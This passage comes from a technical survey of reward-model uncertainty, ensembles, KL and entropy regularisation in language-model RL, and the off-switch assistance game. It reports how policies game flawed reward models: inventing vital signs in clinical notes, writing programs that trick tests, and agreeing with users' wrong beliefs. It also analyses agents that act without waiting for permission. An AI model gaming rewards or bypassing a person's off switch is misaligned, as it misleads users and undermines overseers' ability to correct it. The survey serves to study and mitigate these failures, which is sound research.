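Optimism is right when trying something reveals its reward. In the problem with one unknown action among a hundred, an agent that tries that action first loses 1.5 on average over the whole run. An agent that always avoids it loses 0.5 per round on average, so its average loss reaches 1.5 after three rounds and keeps growing.

*Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018), which introduced K-learning, limits the regret from this optimism by assuming that the posterior narrows with data at least as fast as a normal distribution would. *Matrix games with bandit feedback* (2020) describes K-learning's utility as "risk-seeking" and its optimism as central to the regret bound. A frozen reward model violates the assumption because generating more responses with uncertain rewards never narrows the posterior.

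Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, put both cases into one training objective with a switchable sign. Let L(r) be the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons and J*(r) the highest value that KL-penalised training could achieve if r were the reward. Their method minimises

L(r) − s·η·J*(r),

where η sets the strength. If developers can collect new comparisons during training, s is 1, and the method favours reward functions that promise a high value. If the data is fixed, s is −1, and it favours those that promise little. Adding a constant to every reward would change J* without changing L, so they require the average reward under a chosen "calibration" policy to be zero.

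This avoids estimating the uncertainty of each score, which is difficult for large networks, and Mei and colleagues report better results in both settings. But the pessimistic version reduces to DPO plus a term that pulls the policy towards the calibration policy, so the amount of pessimism about a particular response still depends partly on how often the chosen calibration policy generates it.

### Several reward models in place of one

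The simplest approximation to a reward posterior is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained from different random starting points. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

All three are special or limiting cases of the pessimistic score. As α grows, the adversary's distortions are penalized more heavily and the score approaches the mean. As α shrinks to zero, the score approaches the minimum. If the posterior is normal, the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2α) gives the pessimistic score exactly.

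When the posterior isn't normal, the variance penalty can go badly wrong. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 3 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 2.2 and the minimum −1:

| Temperature α | Exact pessimistic score | Mean minus variance/(2α) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.07 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.36 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −2.92 |

At α = 1, the variance penalty is too small because it ignores the skew towards low scores. At α = 0.25, it gives a score far below that of any reward model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, since the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score. The variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of 71% in an ensemble of five.

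Their paper is theoretical, and its recommended λ can be far from values that have worked. Coste and colleagues got their best results in best-of-n sampling with λ = 0.5. In reinforcement learning they mostly used α = 0.01, for which the formula gives λ = 50. Lowering λ to 0.5 would require giving the adversary its own temperature, a hundred times higher.

### What the ensemble experiments found

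Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the preference labels to simulate disagreement between people.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy, and by about 75% with noisy labels. Two pessimistic rules, taking the ensemble's minimum and penalising its variance, showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2,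 which noticeably lowered the final score.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data but disagreed on the outputs that optimisation selected, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time.

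Reward models that share a pretrained network also share many of its errors. On Reddit summaries, with the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the fine-tuned model's 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network with different seeds, and to 90% with an ensemble of five that were pretrained separately. The choice between mean, median and variance-based rules for combining their scores mattered less than separate pretraining, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

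Combining scores in these ways also requires the reward models to share a zero point. Otherwise, the minimum might come from whichever model's scores for that prompt are lowest overall. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the scores of the two responses in each pair towards zero.

Even the more diverse ensembles failed when all their members shared the same error. Lists made up about 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data, but roughly half of the policy's answers after training against an ensemble. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and omitted numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. If all five reward models give a worthless response a score of 5, their variance is zero, so the mean, the minimum and every pessimistic formula also give it 5.

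### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Ensembles multiply the compute needed to train and run a reward model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore aims for an uncertainty estimate that can be added to any trained reward model. One way to get such an estimate is to use a Bayesian reward head, which puts a probability distribution over the weights of the final layer.

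The final layer multiplies a vector of features h, computed by the rest of the network, by a vector of weights w. If the posterior for w is normal with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the reward for a response with features h is also normal:

mean = mᵀh, variance = hᵀΣh

Comparisons narrow Σ in the directions where the training responses differed. A response with features in some other direction keeps a high variance. The calculation takes one pass through the network and one extra matrix multiplication. Because the posterior is normal, the formula μ − σ²/(2α) is exact.

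Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, treat the features of each response as uncertain too. They require features and weights to be non-negative and give both a prior that favours values near zero, so that each reward is a sum of a few active factors. They aim to give superficial cues such as length little weight, and they report less over-optimisation than with standard reward models.

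The model's distribution over weights describes epistemic uncertainty, which more comparisons would reduce. Its distribution over features is meant to capture ambiguity in people's preferences, which may remain however much data developers collect. The pessimistic formula treats both kinds of uncertainty the same way, so it could permanently penalise a response just because people's tastes differ.

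### Pessimistic best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure uncertainty by how unfamiliar a response is, instead of using a posterior. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then use the network's error on a new response as the measure of uncertainty. Exploration methods reward this kind of error because it indicates novelty, but Yu and colleagues subtract it from the reward score.

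They drew up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. MATH-500 has harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard covers other kinds of reasoning. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
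| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the loss on GSM8K. On the other two benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty, so the improvement there came from choosing typical answers. In one example from the paper, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th, probably because the answer lacked the requested format. A familiar format is useful evidence that an answer to a school mathematics problem is good, but good answers can also be unusual.

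A better network can also make reproduction error less useful as a measure of uncertainty. The larger versions of the small network reproduced the features about twice as accurately, even for unfamiliar responses, but using their error to select answers gave slightly worse results. The choice of features mattered more than the size of the network. The best accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9% with features from a random network and 81.0% with the reward model's own features.

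### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by a factor that grows with doubt:

score = μ / (1 + λ·u)

Here u combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among simulated human annotators. In a 10 × 10 grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, a standard algorithm entered the traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes. The discounted version entered them 274 times, 93.6% fewer.

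The mean reward fell from 166 to 1.2. Most of the original reward came from traps, so a large drop was the intended result. But the true goal was worth 10, and an average of 1.2 leaves it unclear whether the agent usually reached the goal or just stopped collecting reward.

Division, unlike subtraction, also raises the score of an action with a negative estimated value as uncertainty grows. An action with an estimated value of −4 scores −4 when the denominator is 1, but −2 when it is 2. Bradley–Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so applying this formula to a language model would first require deciding which scores count as positive. Singha tested the formula only on grids and simulated robots.

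### Robustness of the direction of an update

In group-based training, the difference between a response's score and the group average is called its advantage, and the sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update. Ono and colleagues ask how far the reward model's final-layer weights would have to move before the advantage A changed sign. If h is the response's feature vector and h̄ the group's average, the distance is

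Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖.

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of weight change to guard against. A response with a small lead and very unusual features has a small Δ, and if Δ is below ε, the method reverses its update. This differs from using a low effective reward because it weakens updates that suppress a response as well as those that reinforce one.

They compared it with a variance-penalised ensemble of three reward models. The figures are win rates against reference answers, as judged by a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano:

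| | Before RL | No correction | Ensemble | Sign robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

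The ensemble did worse than no correction on all four summarisation runs. Its three members were smaller than the single reward model, to keep the total size comparable, which put it at a disadvantage, but using larger members didn't help on Pythia 1B. Sign robustness came first everywhere except on summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, where a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. Ono and colleagues chose every method's settings using win rates from the same judge that scored the results, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

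A KL penalty was still necessary. With its weight at 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the correction.

The method needs no data from the reward model's training, which is convenient when the reward model comes from someone else. Its drawback is that it guards against weight changes of the same size in every direction. A Bayesian head would allow small changes in directions where the comparisons have determined the weights well and large changes in the others.

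### Calibration where the policy goes

A pessimistic score depends on the posterior being accurate for the responses that training will favour, and accuracy on typical responses is weak evidence of that. In the three-response example, a posterior that gave every response a standard deviation of 0.16 would match the typical error on the reference model's responses. But it would lower all three scores by the same amount, so the policy at α = 0.5 would still write the flawed response 50.6% of the time. To keep that response below 1%, its standard deviation would have to be at least 1.5.

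Standard training makes calibration harder even on familiar responses. Hahami and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training usually gives a near-tie and an overwhelming preference the same label. They suggest collecting degrees of confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. This should improve the posterior near the training data.

We may have no data for calibrating uncertainty estimates on inputs far from the training set. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles gave good uncertainty estimates near the boundary between two classes but were overconfident about unfamiliar inputs. They expect the same of other methods that ignore distance from the training data. A Bayesian head does account for distance, but only as measured in the features the network has learnt. If the network represents an exploit and an excellent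 answer with nearly the same features, the head will assign them nearly the same uncertainty.

### Choosing which outputs experts label

New labels can correct a reward model where no posterior would have given a warning, provided that they cover the right outputs. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a developer who can afford a small number of expert labels, uses them to correct an automated judge, and then trains a policy on the corrected judge. They prove that this policy's shortfall in the KL-penalised objective, measured with the true reward, is at most

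C·V/(2α).

V is the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error over the distribution that the developer drew the labelled outputs from. C, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which training could make any output more common than it was in that distribution.

Labelling the reference model's own outputs gives poor coverage. In the three-response example, 100 labelled outputs have only a 10% chance of including the flawed response.

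The proposed alternative, envelope sampling, starts from a set of reward functions close to the judge. For each output, it finds the highest probability that the output would get from training on any one of these functions, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting distribution has the smallest possible worst-case C. If the set allows the judge's error to vary by up to 2 points between outputs, the three responses receive 31%, 34% and 35% of the labels, and the worst-case C falls from about 980 to 2.8. The judge's actual error of 5 points is larger than this set allows, but the flawed response still gets more than a third of the labels.

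Each output's share depends on how common it would become if the judge had underrated it as much as the set allows. This optimism would be dangerous in a rule for training a policy, but here it is cautious because an expert checks the output before training uses its score.

A developer can draw from the envelope by training a policy on the uncorrected judge, generating outputs from it, and keeping the rarer ones with higher probability. Without that last step, labelling the policy's outputs can miss errors when the judge overrates several kinds of output to different degrees, because the policy concentrates on the most overrated kind.

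In one experiment, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model could give only the correct answer or the user's, so Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the tilted distribution exactly. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimising the uncorrected judge at α = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the model's own outputs, the error rate was still above 33%, but with 256 labels on envelope samples it was 2.1%. Labelling both answers to every question took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the original model.

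The other experiment involved real training. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and an automated judge scored them for completeness. Because the judge rewarded recorded vital signs, it also rewarded notes that invented them. Another model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the researchers then trained the policy with DPO:

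| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on the model's own notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality barely rose above where it started. GPT-5.6 Terra supplied both the expert labels and the quality scores, so the experiment would not have revealed an error in its judgement. The guarantee also assumes that the judge is already close to the truth, which Dandapanthula and colleagues say developers typically cannot verify.

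## The gap between the ideal policy and the trained network

The tilted distribution is the best policy among all distributions over responses. Training searches only the distributions that one neural network can represent, and it stops after a limited number of noisy updates. The trained policy can produce much less varied responses than the ideal one, even when the reward is exactly right.

### Variety among correct answers

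On many mathematics and programming tasks, a program can check each answer and give it a reward of 1 or 0, so all correct answers tie for the highest reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as α approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the "filtered model", which is the reference model with every wrong answer removed. If the reference model writes one correct proof four times as often as another, so does the filtered model.

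Scores from a learned reward model rarely tie, so the ideal policy itself is nearly deterministic at a small α, such as the 0.05 that Çağatan and Akgün used. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimum gives every response a nonzero probability. But that probability can be tiny. In the three-response example at α = 0.25, the ordinary response falls from 70% under the reference model to 0.008% under the optimum.

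Without a KL penalty, training narrows the policy even among answers with equal reward. Suppose the policy gives one correct answer a probability of 0.4, another correct answer 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.5. A policy-gradient update changes each answer's logit (the network output that sets its probability) in proportion to its probability times its advantage. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, so the update raises the first logit four times as much as the second. If each answer has its own logit and the gradients are exact, the odds between the two correct answers grow from 4:1 to about 30:1 by the point where the policy is right 99% of the time.

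*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward mode collapse to the expected-reward objective, and notes that a KL penalty only counteracts this pressure and needs careful tuning. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more.

In the small example, any positive α would eventually bring the odds back to 4 to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a similar effect in a test with 100 actions, where two separate groups of 25 earned the reward. GRPO covered both groups at every positive KL weight.

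A network that cannot represent the ideal distribution has to give up part of it. Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for a problem with five possible answers:

| | Reference model | Filtered model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer 1 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | 5% |
| Correct answer 2 | 22% | 44% | 40.9% | 5% |
| Correct answer 3 | 18% | 36% | 33.5% | 88% |
| The two wrong answers | 50% | 0% | 7% | 2% |

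Policy A is close to the filtered model but makes more errors. Policy B nearly always gives the same answer. B is five percentage points more accurate than A, but its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.78 nats higher. When α is below about 0.064, the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra penalty. If a network can remove its last errors only by concentrating on a few answers, a small α therefore favours that concentration.

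*ARMOR* (2026) connects this to the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖π0) penalises a policy for writing what the reference model rarely writes, but not directly for dropping what the reference model often writes. If the reference model splits its probability equally between two proofs, a policy that always writes the same one has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. At α = 0.01 the penalty is 0.007, less than 1% of the reward for a correct answer. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π0‖π), would be infinite.

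An implementation can accidentally reverse the direction of the KL penalty. One popular estimator of the penalty averages π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π) over sampled responses. Its expected value is correct, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that differentiating it with the samples held fixed gives the gradient of KL(π0‖π). The optimum is then no longer the tilted distribution.

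Many developers leave the penalty out when they train models to reason. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits it because its effect in such training is often "negligible or counterproductive". *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves variety if the base model is reasonably capable, but somewhat lowers training accuracy.

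### Entropy per token and entropy per response

The theory is about the entropy of complete responses. A common implementation instead adds the entropy of the next-token distribution to the PPO loss, at each position in the sampled responses. The difference shows up in the gradient. For complete responses, Shen derives

∇H = −E[Σ_h ∇log π(a_h|s_h) · Σ_{t≥h} log π(a_t|s_t)],

where h and t number the tokens. Each token gets credit for its own randomness and for that of everything after it. The bonus in the PPO loss keeps only the term with t = h, so it ignores how a token affects the entropy of later choices.

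Suppose a response starts with either token A, which allows only one ending, or token B, which allows 100, and all 101 responses earn the same reward. The token-level entropy bonus makes A and B equally likely. Maximising the entropy of complete responses instead makes all 101 equally likely, so B has a probability of about 99%. Levine draws this distinction between entropy regularisation and the maximum-entropy objective.

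Lowering a language model's sampling temperature has a similar limitation. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as calibrated if its entropy equals its average log loss on human text. In theory, one could calibrate a model by raising the probability of every complete text to the same power and rescaling, but the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. The paper proves that adjusting one token at a time can also work, given a way to predict the entropy of the text that follows each token. In its experiments, base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew with the length of the text. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy, too far in the largest models.

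Even the entropy of complete responses is an imperfect measure of variety, since it treats two wordings of the same proof as different. In the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taricco (2026) warns that different kinds of entropy are related but not interchangeable. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs and counted how many kinds of route appeared in 64 attempts. Token-level entropy did not capture this variety. Policies trained with GRPO used relatively few kinds of route despite a KL penalty, and rewarding variety directly increased the number significantly.

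### How entropy collapses on mathematics and code

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Average entropy per token dropped sharply and then declined to nearly zero. On average, 73% of the drop and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. The two were related by

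R = −a·exp(H) + b,

where R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. The quantity exp(H) is roughly the number of tokens the policy is choosing between. As that number falls to 1, accuracy rises in a straight line to a ceiling of b − a. On this curve, a policy whose entropy has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 nats has already made 84% of the improvement available to it.

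Cui and colleagues attribute the fall in entropy to which tokens training reinforces. Suppose there are two possible tokens. Raising the correct token's probability from 90% to 95% lowers the entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, but raising it from 10% to 20% increases the entropy from 0.33 to 0.50 nats. In their runs, the tokens with high advantages were mostly ones that already had high probability under the policy, so entropy kept falling.

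Shen gives a reason why learning then stalls. For a softmax policy with a separate logit for each choice, the size of the expected reward's gradient is at most twice the policy's entropy. A policy with almost no entropy therefore hardly changes, whether or not its answers are correct.

The fitted curve describes training without intervention, and accuracy can improve without a loss of entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and overtook the accuracy of the run without the bonus. Across benchmarks, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions, so entropy alone does not reliably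 predict performance.

Clipping also affects entropy. With the usual limit of 20%, one round of updates can raise a token's probability from 1% to only about 1.2%, but from 90% to 100%. Jin and colleagues found that raising the upper limit to 28% prevented the collapse. But *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that with the higher limit, performance still stalled later in the run. The model's high-entropy words also became less varied, shifting from "wait" and "perhaps" to "so" and "let".

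Entropy collapse also makes the policy's probabilities less informative. Before training, Jin and colleagues' model generally gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Training raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap. An entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.001 or 0.002 reduced this overconfidence, and a negative coefficient made it worse. However, an entropy bonus does not make the policy uncertain about the program that checks its answers.

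### The weak effect of a plain bonus, and AEnt

Shen reports that Cui and colleagues got the same validation accuracy on some mathematics tasks with entropy bonuses of different sizes. Shen's method, AEnt, restricts the bonus to the policy's most likely tokens and adjusts its coefficient during training.

In one run, Shen set a target range of 0.15 to 0.24 for the clamped entropy. The coefficient started at 0.002. It increased when entropy fell below the range and decreased when entropy rose above it.

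The table shows average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from Shen's results:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 50.3% |
| GRPO | 45.0% | 61.6% |
| GRPO with a plain bonus | 45.2% | 62.5% |
| GRPO with AEnt | 46.8% | 64.4% |

In the Qwen run, GRPO had lost most of its entropy after about 175 steps, and entropy under the plain bonus began to fluctuate wildly. Test scores for both methods levelled off at about the same time, while AEnt's continued to improve. AEnt matched GRPO's best score after 35 GPU hours instead of 57, though it needed 69 to reach its own best.

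These gains are modest, and Shen chose each method's best checkpoint by its test score, which inflates all the results. Shen argues against a plain bonus because the vocabulary is too large, but in the Qwen run the clamp removed only a third of the vocabulary, lowering the maximum entropy per token from about 11.9 to 11.5 nats. The clamp may help for some other reason, but Shen gives no theoretical analysis of it. A fixed coefficient gave similar accuracy in one comparison, but entropy and response length grew out of control.

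Cui and colleagues instead limit the updates that reduce entropy most. Clip-Cov blocks updates to some of the tokens with both high probability and high advantage, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens where this combination is strongest. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for their code, Clip-Cov raises GRPO's average on seven benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.4% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 50.3% for a 32B model, while KL-Cov raises it to 40.6% and 52.2%. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Policy Optimization*, found smaller effects with a baseline that already used the higher clipping limit. Both methods raised the average by about 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-7B, but on Qwen3-14B Clip-Cov lowered it by 0.2 points and KL-Cov raised it by 0.3.

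All of this work uses entropy for exploration. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers "to avoid reward hacking". If a learned reward model is flawed, a policy that keeps exploring might also find more responses that exploit it.

### Training towards the target distribution

If the direction of the divergence causes the problem, one remedy is to minimise KL(π*‖π) instead. Distributional policy gradients do this by giving each sampled response a weight of π*(y)/π(y). A correct answer that should have a probability of 20% but has fallen to 2% gets a weight of 10. But the weight has no effect if the answer becomes so rare that the policy never samples it.

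When the reward is checkable, developers can train toward the filtered model more simply by sampling answers from the reference model, discarding the wrong ones, and training the policy to imitate the rest. This takes a lot of computation for hard problems. If the reference model is right once in 1,000 attempts, each training example takes 1,000 attempts on average. Dymetman also points to work with Kruszewski and colleagues on a family of divergences between the two directions.

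Flow-based methods learn the normalising constant Z as well as the policy. When π is the tilted distribution, log π(y) − log π0(y) − r(y)/α + log Z is zero for every response, so training can reduce the square of this quantity. FlowRL takes this general approach, but *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that it still minimises KL(π‖π*) and so remains prone to collapse. The paper proposes reducing the squared difference between the policy's distribution over sampled responses and the target's. Like the weights above, this method cannot restore an answer that no longer appears in the samples.

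*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) keeps ordinary reinforcement learning but changes the KL penalty. The new penalty applies only to the distribution among correct answers, so the policy can become more accurate without being penalised as long as it preserves the relative probabilities of those answers. On mathematics datasets, the new penalty performed and generalised better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength.

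Matching the target policy more closely corrects distortions that come from training, but it also reproduces any error in the target. Suppose the reference model solves a programming task 20% of the time, writes a program that tricks the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. If the target keeps only the programs that pass the tests, it contains about 95% real solutions and 5% tricks. A method that matches this target exactly keeps the tricks at 5%. A policy that collapses might end up producing only real solutions or only tricks, depending on which programs it happened to reinforce early.

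If the learned score rates tricks above real solutions, a network that closely matches the ideal policy can do worse than one that has barely been trained, as in the three-response example at α = 0.5.

### Agents that use tools

Agentic Monte Carlo, the sampling method of Hwang and colleagues, uses a learned value function to decide which of 15 parallel runs to drop and which to duplicate. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 on their three simulated tasks:

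| Task and model | One run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Shopping, GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Science, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Science, GPT-5.1 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Crafting, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Crafting, GPT-5.1 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best, except in crafting with Llama. The method approaches the tilted distribution only as the number of runs grows, and choosing the highest-scoring run at the end moves the result away from that distribution. In crafting with GPT-5.1, duplicating runs hurt results overall. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the value function's training data had too little variety, which led the method to drop promising runs.

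Keeping the best run also rewards luck if the tools respond at random. An action that works 10% of the time has a 79% chance of working in at least one of 15 independent runs. A sampling method could leave the environment's probabilities unchanged, as Levine's fix requires, by weighting each action by exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/α) before the tool responds, with Q averaged over the possible responses. A run would then gain no extra copies from a lucky response.

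Hwang and colleagues partly achieve this by accident. To simplify training, their value function predicts the ordinary average of future rewards instead of the average of their exponentials, so it does not overvalue lucky future outcomes. But the method still compares runs after the tools have responded.

### Exact actions and the value of having options

Even with the right form of inference, an entropy bonus can lead an agent away from tasks that require exact actions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent chooses two numbers in turn, each between −1 and 1. A negative first number leads to a good state and a positive one to a bad state. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1.

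The best plan is to enter the good state and choose a number near zero. At α = 1, ignoring a slight discount on later rewards, the soft values of the two states are

good state: log(0.2·exp(1) + 1.8·exp(−20)) = −0.61

bad state: log(2·exp(−1)) = −0.31.

The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can act completely at random there, so the ideal maximum-entropy policy enters it about 58% of the time. Soft actor-critic's policy could have only one peak, and training centred it on the numbers leading to the bad state. This restriction turned the objective's slight preference for the bad state into a nearly consistent choice. Below α ≈ 0.87, the good state has the higher soft value.

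Zhang and colleagues prove that adding suitable intermediate states to a problem with continuous actions can give the maximum-entropy optimum any behaviour at any state without changing the policy that earns the most reward.

They also compared soft actor-critic with PPO on simulated control tasks, using five random seeds. PPO did better at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. On the quadrotor, soft actor-critic learnt well with simplified physics but always failed with realistic physics. The two algorithms differ in more than their use of entropy, so more convincing evidence about entropy's effect comes from a modified soft actor-critic that ignored future entropy wherever that entropy substantially changed the estimated values. This version corrected most of the mistakes with the vehicle and the quadrotor. Entropy was useful in other tasks, such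 as getting round a wall, where PPO converged on a poor solution.

The token-level bonus in the PPO loss would do better in the two-decision example because it ignores future entropy. At α = 1, the agent would choose almost perfectly in the good state, so that state would have a value of about 1 and the bad state −1. The agent would then enter the good state 88% of the time. The full maximum-entropy objective is closer to the theory of inference, but it makes the bad state attractive by rewarding future entropy.

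A KL penalty towards a competent reference model can also remove the trap. If the reference model chooses a number between −0.1 and 0.1 in the good state 90% of the time, that state's soft value rises to 0.89, while the bad state's falls to −1. Language-model agents often need exact actions, such as a file path or a payment amount, and a good reference model already gives most of its probability to valid ones. Added randomness can undo this advantage over a long task. If each of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of being a random token that ruins the task, the agent succeeds only 37% of the time.

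## Whether the trained model would ask, wait or accept correction

A good reference model can help an agent write a valid file path, but the agent cannot learn from it whether this user wants that file deleted. A careful person who was unsure would ask, or at least wait before doing anything irreversible, and would stop if the user objected. This behaviour is the main reason some researchers want AI systems to be uncertain about their reward. An agent has reason to behave this way only if it can learn something about the reward from people's answers, and neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty represents that possibility.

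### Acting, stopping or asking

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a person and a robot as players who receive the same reward, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible rewards and updates it by watching what the person does. Researchers now call this an assistance game.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a very small assistance game. A robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a person. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

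Suppose the robot's action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −12. Acting at once yields −1 on average, and stopping yields 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows the action's value allows it when it is worth +10 and stops it when it is worth −12, which yields 5 on average.

More generally, let h(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

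E[h(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always decides correctly, a robot never loses expected value by letting that person decide whether it should act, and gains some whenever it believes the action could turn out well or badly. The robot therefore needs no separate rule telling it to obey.

An agent that keeps only the average reward treats the action as worth exactly −1. It expects an informed person to refuse, so it values asking at 0, the same as stopping. The average is enough for choosing an action only if the agent cannot learn more about the reward, and it can learn more from a person with an off switch.

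With an entropy bonus at α = 1, this agent acts 16% of the time, stops 42% of the time and asks 42% of the time. Asking is still worth no more to it than stopping, so even a small penalty for asking would make stopping more attractive. An agent that used the whole distribution would give up to 5 units of reward to ask. Raising the temperature moves all three shares towards a third, so the agent goes ahead without permission more often.

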